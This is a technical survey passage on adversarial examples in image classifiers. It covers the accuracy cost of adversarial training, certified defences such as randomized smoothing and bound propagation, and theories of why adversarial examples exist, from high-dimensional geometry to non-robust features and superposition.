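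The ImageNet figure is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255, because the perturbation limit for ImageNet is half as large and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

### What robustness costs

A loss of 7.6 points means that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 96% accuracy might have 88% after adversarial training. A company that rarely faces attackers may decide that the added robustness isn't worth the extra errors, which affect every user. The loss has become smaller, however. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models in that category.

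These comparisons are approximate. For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a similar design instead. This made the most difference on CIFAR-100. Some robust models also had millions of extra training images that the ordinary ones did not, so adversarial training itself may lower accuracy by more than the measured difference.

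Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute, because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as usual. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines to train an ImageNet network against PGD.

Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by going back to the fast gradient sign method, but started each attack from a random point within the budget. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy against PGD, about the same as the 2017 result. They also found that a network trained this way can abruptly lose its robustness to PGD, which they called catastrophic overfitting. They suspected that this had caused earlier one-step training to fail.

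### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues gave a simple case in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into stripes that alternate between two classes, and each stripe is as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that matches the stripes makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify every input by moving each one into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and an attacker can't increase its error rate. No classifier can be both accurate and robust here, because the budget is too large relative to the width of the stripes.

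Others had proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness also arises on certain problems when the classifier has to be linear. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a more encouraging result for classifiers whose border can take any shape. They bounded the greatest distance between the border that is best on unaltered inputs and the one that is best under attack. This distance is at most a constant times the attack budget ε if the first border is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. The most robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks.

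The theorem is consistent with the losses that Bunzel measured. It limits how far the border moves, but clean accuracy depends on how many images lie in the strip the border crosses, so a small move through a crowded region can cause many errors. The theorem also covers only two classes and assumes that training finds the best possible border, which a real network may be unable to represent or learn.

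The amount of data is another difference. For a finite training set, the proof requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and a budget of 8/255 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the practical requirement may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that.

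Much of the measured loss may therefore come from limited data and imperfect networks. The experiment by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, since adding synthetic images raised both clean and robust accuracy. Even with perfect training, the two would still conflict to some extent wherever the perturbation budget is large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another, as with the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

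### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kind and size of change it saw in training. The MNIST network that Mądry's team trained with a budget of 0.3 was 89.3% accurate against their strongest attack at that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a single budget became robust only to that budget, so the team drew a new budget at random for each image. These budgets don't limit an attacker who rotates an object or sticks a conspicuous patch on it.

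Researchers have also tested robust models on images far from their training data. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make pictures that two of them labeled differently, each with high confidence. One might label a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

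On pictures designed to make them disagree, the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The test's design partly explains the classifiers' scores. Each person had to choose between the answers of two classifiers that disagreed, so exactly one of the two matched each choice, and the four had to average 50%. But no classifier scored far higher than the rest, as one that classified the pictures as people do could have.

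The researchers also tested 17 other robust models, a more informative comparison because these models had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust models were not noticeably closer to human judgement. The min-max problem requires a stable label within a small distance of each training image, but it does not directly constrain where the network draws its borders beyond that distance.

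## Defences with a mathematical guarantee, since 2018

The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model is measured by attacking it, so a better attack could still lower the figure. A certified defence instead proves, for a particular image, that no change within the budget can alter the predicted label. This guarantee also covers attacks within the budget that have not been invented yet.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Most methods are sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify an image wrongly but may fail to certify a safe one. Exact methods avoid such failures, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the exact problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm solves it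 quickly in every case.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter enclosed all the outputs an attacker could produce in a larger but simpler shape. If the label is the same throughout that shape, no allowed change to the input can alter the label.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used an even simpler method, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. With a budget of 0.1, both pixels of the toy stop sign lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives these ranges:

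- stop logit, 4a + 2b: from 2.4 to 3.6
- yield logit, a + 3b: from 1.6 to 2.4
- speed-limit logit, 2a − 2b: from −0.4 to 0.4

The method then checks the worst-case margin against every rival class. The lowest "stop" logit minus the highest "yield" logit is zero, so the method can't certify the image, even though the true worst-case margin is 0.6. The bound is too low because "stop" is lowest when both pixels are dark and "yield" is highest when both are bright, which can't happen in the same image. With a budget of 0.05, the bound on the margin is 0.5 and the method certifies the image. Intervals can certify this image only for budgets below 0.1, although its label is safe up to 0.25.

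In a deep network, this slack can build up from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues found that the bounds were often loose for ordinary networks but became tight when a network was trained with them. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255 in L-infinity. Its accuracy under an actual attack was 35.4%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.1 percentage points above the certified figure. But its clean accuracy was 48.9%, and the leading adversarially trained model scores about twice as high both on clean images and under attack.

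### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs to follow every layer, and in 2019 it did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by treating the network as a sealed box. Their method turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every input value.
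2. Run each copy through the base classifier and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change if the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies get the label "stop" and 10% get "yield". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

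The formula works because changing the image only shifts the centre of a large cloud of noisy copies. For an image with 150,528 inputs, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius. The clouds around the original and altered images therefore overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change.

To find the limit, Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes after a shift of length s. The answer is one with a flat border at right angles to the shift. Its share of votes for the original label falls to

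Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the label could change. Every other base classifier with the same starting votes keeps at least as large a share after the same shift.

The result is also tight, meaning that no method can guarantee a larger radius knowing only the base classifier's vote probabilities. For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the exact distance to the border. If the toy classifier chose only between "stop" and "yield", it would label 73.6% of noisy copies "stop" with σ = 0.5, and R would be 0.316, the same distance that HopSkipJump was approaching from above.

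### Sampling error and the number of copies

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to count how often that label appeared. From this count they computed a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. They set p_B to one minus this bound, which simplifies the formula to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the bound is below one half, the method abstains.

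With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, the number of copies has this effect:

| Copies | Votes for "stop" | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

Large radii need many copies even when the vote is unanimous. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies are therefore too few to certify a radius of 1.

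More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with noise of σ = 0.25 had 77% clean accuracy, 42% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and 0% at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, these figures were 47%, 34% and 22%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. An attacker might try to change this choice, so a second smoothed model chooses σ and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at a radius of 2. A model with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4% at the smaller radius but none at the larger one.

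### Certified accuracy since 2019

The base classifier has to recognise images through heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Many newer systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model and then classify the cleaned image, which lets them use a large classifier that somebody else has already trained. But the denoiser makes mistakes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that led to especially harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

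The table compares their certified accuracies with the best that Cohen and colleagues reported at each L2 radius.

| Images | Radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 40% |

The formula for the radius has not changed, so the gains come from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy inputs. The 2025 ImageNet figures are rough because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so a result of 64% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

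Papers also report the average certified radius over a test set, but this can mislead. Sun, Mao and colleagues proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. They also found that training methods had raised the average by making models more robust on easy images while making them less robust on hard ones.

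### Guarantees from the margin

A third kind of certificate needs neither noise nor intervals. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most it can magnify a change: if the image moves by a distance s, the list of logits moves by at most L × s. Brau and colleagues give the resulting L2 radius as

(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 × L)

For the toy classifier, L is about 5.13 and the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 0.138. This is less than half the true distance of 0.316, but computing it takes only one pass through the model and involves no sampling error.

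Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for a deep network, but this L is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers that can't magnify changes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this in *LipNeXt* with matrices that rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, and scaled the design to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, a smaller version certified 81.7% of images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with 92.7% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the largest version certified 41.2% at the same radius, and a version trained for larger changes certified 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing does much better at a radius of 1, but needs far more computation per image.

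### What the guarantees leave out

The certified changes are small. Cohen and colleagues point out that an L2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each. A guarantee at that radius doesn't cover an attacker who changes every pixel by 8 levels.

Smoothing gives especially weak guarantees in L-infinity. If an attacker changes each of d inputs by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only

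R / √d

An L2 radius of 1 on an ImageNet photograph guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 0.66/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees 2.3/255. Other kinds of noise don't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reached a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class.

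People and models can recognise an image through more noise when its resolution is higher. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified L2 radius. But this also doubles √d, where d is the number of input values. The L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, so it stays the same.

A certificate also applies only to the norm it was computed for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 21.0%. Such an attack can move an image by an L2 distance of up to 1.74, far outside the certified radius, so the result doesn't contradict the certificate. Rotating an image or adding a conspicuous patch can also move it far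 outside a certified radius.

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If the model confidently labels a stop sign as a yield sign, the certificate guarantees that it will give every nearby image the same wrong label.

### The cost of smoothing

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Returning a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by changing an image until the vote is almost tied, even if the change stays within the certified radius.

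Diffusion models can make certification even slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that one earlier method took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image. They trained one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier, which cut computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with diffusion-based smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an approximate calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing.

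Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save time by accepting a weaker guarantee. They use a quick test, tuned on a sample of ordinary images, to decide whether to trust each label. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, the test needed 51 passes through the model per image instead of 2,000, and approved 56% of images compared with 70% for full smoothing. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all cases will involve an approved image whose label an attack has changed. This guarantee does not hold for each image or class separately, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter may succeed in more than 5% of cases.

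### Why publishing probabilities cannot void a guarantee

A certificate shows that no adversarial examples exist within the radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every change shorter than R, so it holds whether the attacker computed the change from the weights, estimated it from returned probabilities or guessed it. Wong and Kolter likewise stated their guarantee for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier.

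A service could even publish the vote shares so that customers can work out the radius themselves. The guarantee also applies when an attacker has altered the image before the service receives it. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original lies inside the certified region and must have the same label.

Smoothing needs only the noise to be secret. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could design a change for those particular noisy copies, so Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the service draws new noise for every query. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and an attacker who submits the same image thousands of times gets a new chance at a wrong certificate each time.

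Output probabilities can still help an attacker who changes the image beyond the certified radius. The vote shares change smoothly as the image changes, so the attacker can estimate their gradient and follow it. The vote shares also show which images have the smallest radii and are likely to be the easiest to attack.

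## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist, since 2018

Researchers can train robust models and certify their predictions without knowing why ordinary networks are easy to fool. The linear explanation from 2014 describes how thousands of tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output, but not why training produces networks in which that change leads to a wrong answer. Since 2018, researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the amount of training data, the patterns in that data and how networks store what they have learned.

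### Errors close to almost every point

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether geometry alone could put an error near almost every input of a very accurate classifier. They used an artificial problem with a known right answer. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which one. The spheres are in 500-dimensional space, so each point is a list of 500 numbers.

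"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained a network to tell two concentric spheres apart, using 50 million random points, and found no errors on 20 million test points. It then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct answer never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors the attack found were 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

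On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 500 dimensions this is 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around any equator. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error. The greatest possible average distance is roughly

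Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. To double the distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all close to this limit. On this problem, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

A model can also stop making errors. One design, which squares its internal values, learned a perfect border from 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same design made no errors in random tests, but its border was badly warped in most of the 500 directions. These flaws cancel out at a random point, but an attacker can choose a point where they add up. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly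 perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

### From spheres to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It applies to any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. The share of that class's images that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can push into another class with an L2 change of at most ε, is at least

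1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the images of the class cluster together. If they were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1, and an L2 change of 1 would be enough to cause misclassification for at least 99.97% of them. Real photographs cluster far more tightly. If the images of a class were spread evenly over half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072. The formula would then give no guarantee until the L2 change, ε, reached about 18, while a budget of 8/255 per input allows at most 1.74.

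Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more inputs makes a problem harder. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the best achievable robustness if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger images, but adversarially trained ones did not, as the proof implies. A digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 inputs, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of inputs.

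Human vision is a problem for the geometric explanation. If high dimensions made adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier, people should have them too, but *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people seem to be both accurate and robust. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can follow the gradient of a human brain to search for adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues found more direct evidence on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits, with an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier of similar accuracy to be about five times as robust.

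*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry by itself probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. However, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a similar geometric argument to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks are untrained, so patterns in the training data can't be the only cause.

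### Too little training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a classifier needs to be accurate with how many it needs to be robust. In their simplest problem, each example is a fixed pattern of d numbers, or the negative of that pattern, plus random noise. The numbers in the pattern have a typical size of 1, but the noise can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4) (d^(1/4) is 7.4 when d is 3,072). Noise that large hides the pattern in any single number, but a classifier can combine the evidence from all of them. They proved that a linear classifier trained on only one example can get 99% of new examples right, by using that example as its weights.

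These weights consist mostly of noise, and an attacker can exploit every one of them. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the classifier becomes robust once n exceeds a constant times

ε² × √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, whatever type of model it uses.

Experiments with real images fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 87% clean test accuracy and withstood attacks on nearly all its training images, but on only 47% of test images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The later gains in robust accuracy from training on synthetic images are stronger evidence.

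On some datasets, a network can be made robust without the extra training examples. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can erase small changes by rounding each pixel to whichever is closer. Schmidt and colleagues proved that such rounding removes the need for more data in a simplified problem with two-valued inputs. On MNIST, adding the rounding step to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best defences at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

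An experiment the following year found that when an attacker alters an image of a cat so that a model labels it "dog", the altered image contains information that helps to recognise real dogs. It would contain no such information if adversarial changes only exploited accidents of the training sample, as they do in the noisy-pattern problem.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the class but that people don't notice. Andrew Ilyas had also worked on the score-based attacks of 2018. In the 2019 paper, a feature is any number computed from an image, scaled so that it averages zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of

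label × feature

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test.

Suppose a broad pattern averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint pattern averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the broad pattern identifies the animal 84% of the time, and the sign of the faint one 98%. An attacker who can shift each pattern by 0.03 can reduce these figures to 83% and 16%. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the faint pattern.

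To test whether vulnerability comes from the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the robust features:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. For each training image, pick a second training image at random.
3. Change the second image until the network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for both.
4. Give the changed image the first image's label.

The features that the robust network uses now match the label, while the other features come from the randomly chosen image and have no connection with it. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The table shows accuracy on the original test images, with perturbation budgets measured in L2 distance.

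| Training method | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust, budget 0.25 | Robust, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Control | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network partly robust, though much less robust than the adversarially trained one. This also happened when the new network had a different design from the one in step 1, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

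For the second data set, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the results look like barely altered photographs with incorrect labels. They trained new networks on this data set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

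| Label given to each training image | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no adversarial change | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When labels are reassigned in a fixed order, every cat image might be labeled "dog". A network that learned what people see in these images would then call every real cat a dog and get every test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that the tiny adversarial changes did more to help the network recognize real dogs than the visible cats did to mislead it.

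This also helps explain transfer, since networks trained on similar images can learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images also tended to be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50.

Non-robust features may be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer had given an image. For most of the adversarial images, they chose the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

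### Replies to the 2019 experiments

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. In one, Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples are therefore closer to plain errors, or "bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accepted that there can be other causes, but argued that models will remain vulnerable as long as training lets them use non-robust features.

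Gabriel Goh found that a little information from robust features can leak into the randomly relabelled images and slightly raise a network's test accuracy. Leakage explains the fixed-order result less plausibly, because there the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that a feature could meet the definition of "useful and non-robust" merely by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks trained on relabelled images could not have learned the real classes from such combinations.

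### Overlapping features in toy networks

Adversarial examples may also arise from how a network stores its features, which the 2019 experiments do not show. A layer that outputs 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. With three features in two dimensions, for example, the directions can be 120 degrees apart, and raising one feature by 1 then changes the reading for each of the others by −0.5. This interference is usually harmless because most features are absent from most images, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising them all by 0.1 raises the reading for the target by 0.5.

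Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that interference might be linked to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It uses more superposition when the features are rarer, so they trained 30 networks on data with different levels of feature rarity. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

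*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied toy classifiers with more classes than dimensions. The researchers calculated from the weights which input change would do the most damage, and found that its average cosine similarity with the changes PGD found was at least 0.92. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

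Attacks transferred more often between networks that arranged their features similarly. When the features in the data were independent of one another, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when the features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, and the networks learned nearly the same arrangement.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used Gorton and Lewis's toy network to connect superposition with non-robust features. He made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, and counted the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of feature rarity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. He concluded that robust training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store.

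This is a narrow test of the idea. The toy network reconstructs its inputs and has no classes to predict, so its weak features are not "useful" in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues meant. The strong features are also 30 times as large as the weak ones. Since the loss is the squared error, failing to reconstruct a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a strong one.

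### Overlapping features in real networks

No one can directly measure how much superposition a real image classifier contains, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change it directly, so they could only test whether robustness affects superposition, using a proxy. They took ResNet-18 classifiers trained for different levels of robustness on ImageNet and measured the error of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's output from a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust classifiers, which suggests less superposition. Robust training might make a layer's output easier to rebuild for some other reason, but Gorton and Lewis could not think of one.

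They also used the autoencoders in the ordinary way, to count active features. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, as expected from interference, but examples from the single-step method activated only 2% more.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. They used the output weights to predict how an attack that turns "truck" into "car" would affect the logits of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with the narrowest layer and 89.3% with the widest.

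In transformers without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect. As the penalty reduced the network's representations from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference at the output therefore matters in heavily compressed networks but predicts little about attacks on less compressed ones. Earlier layers may contain more interference. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

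### The dimension of a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class, including those that look like nothing to a person. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, "confidently" meant with a probability above 0.9. To sample the manifold, they started from random noise and followed the input gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

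They then measured in how many directions the samples vary. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances along the samples' main directions, the participation ratio is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

With three equal variances, this gives 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it gives 36/18, or 2, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Their second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. It gives only a lower limit when the true dimension is high.

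Photographs from one CIFAR-10 class had a participation ratio of about 10, compared with about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network. The second measure gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. On ImageNet, photographs had a participation ratio of about 20, compared with more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP, which matches images to captions, had similarly high figures, even for a caption of random letters.

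Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so such a network confidently assigns vastly more images to "cat" than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large passes close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs. They illustrate this by placing an ellipsoid with d dimensions at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance to it from a random point includes the term

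(D − d) / 6

because each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend contributes 1/6. For CIFAR-10, this term is 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060.

The pattern held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, where those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that were also farther from random images. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The most robust networks averaged about 250, still 25 times the figure for photographs. Samples from most sets looked like noise, but a few of the lowest-dimensional sets in robust networks produced recognisable animals, including a deer from a set with a participation ratio of 80 in a network with 71% robust accuracy.

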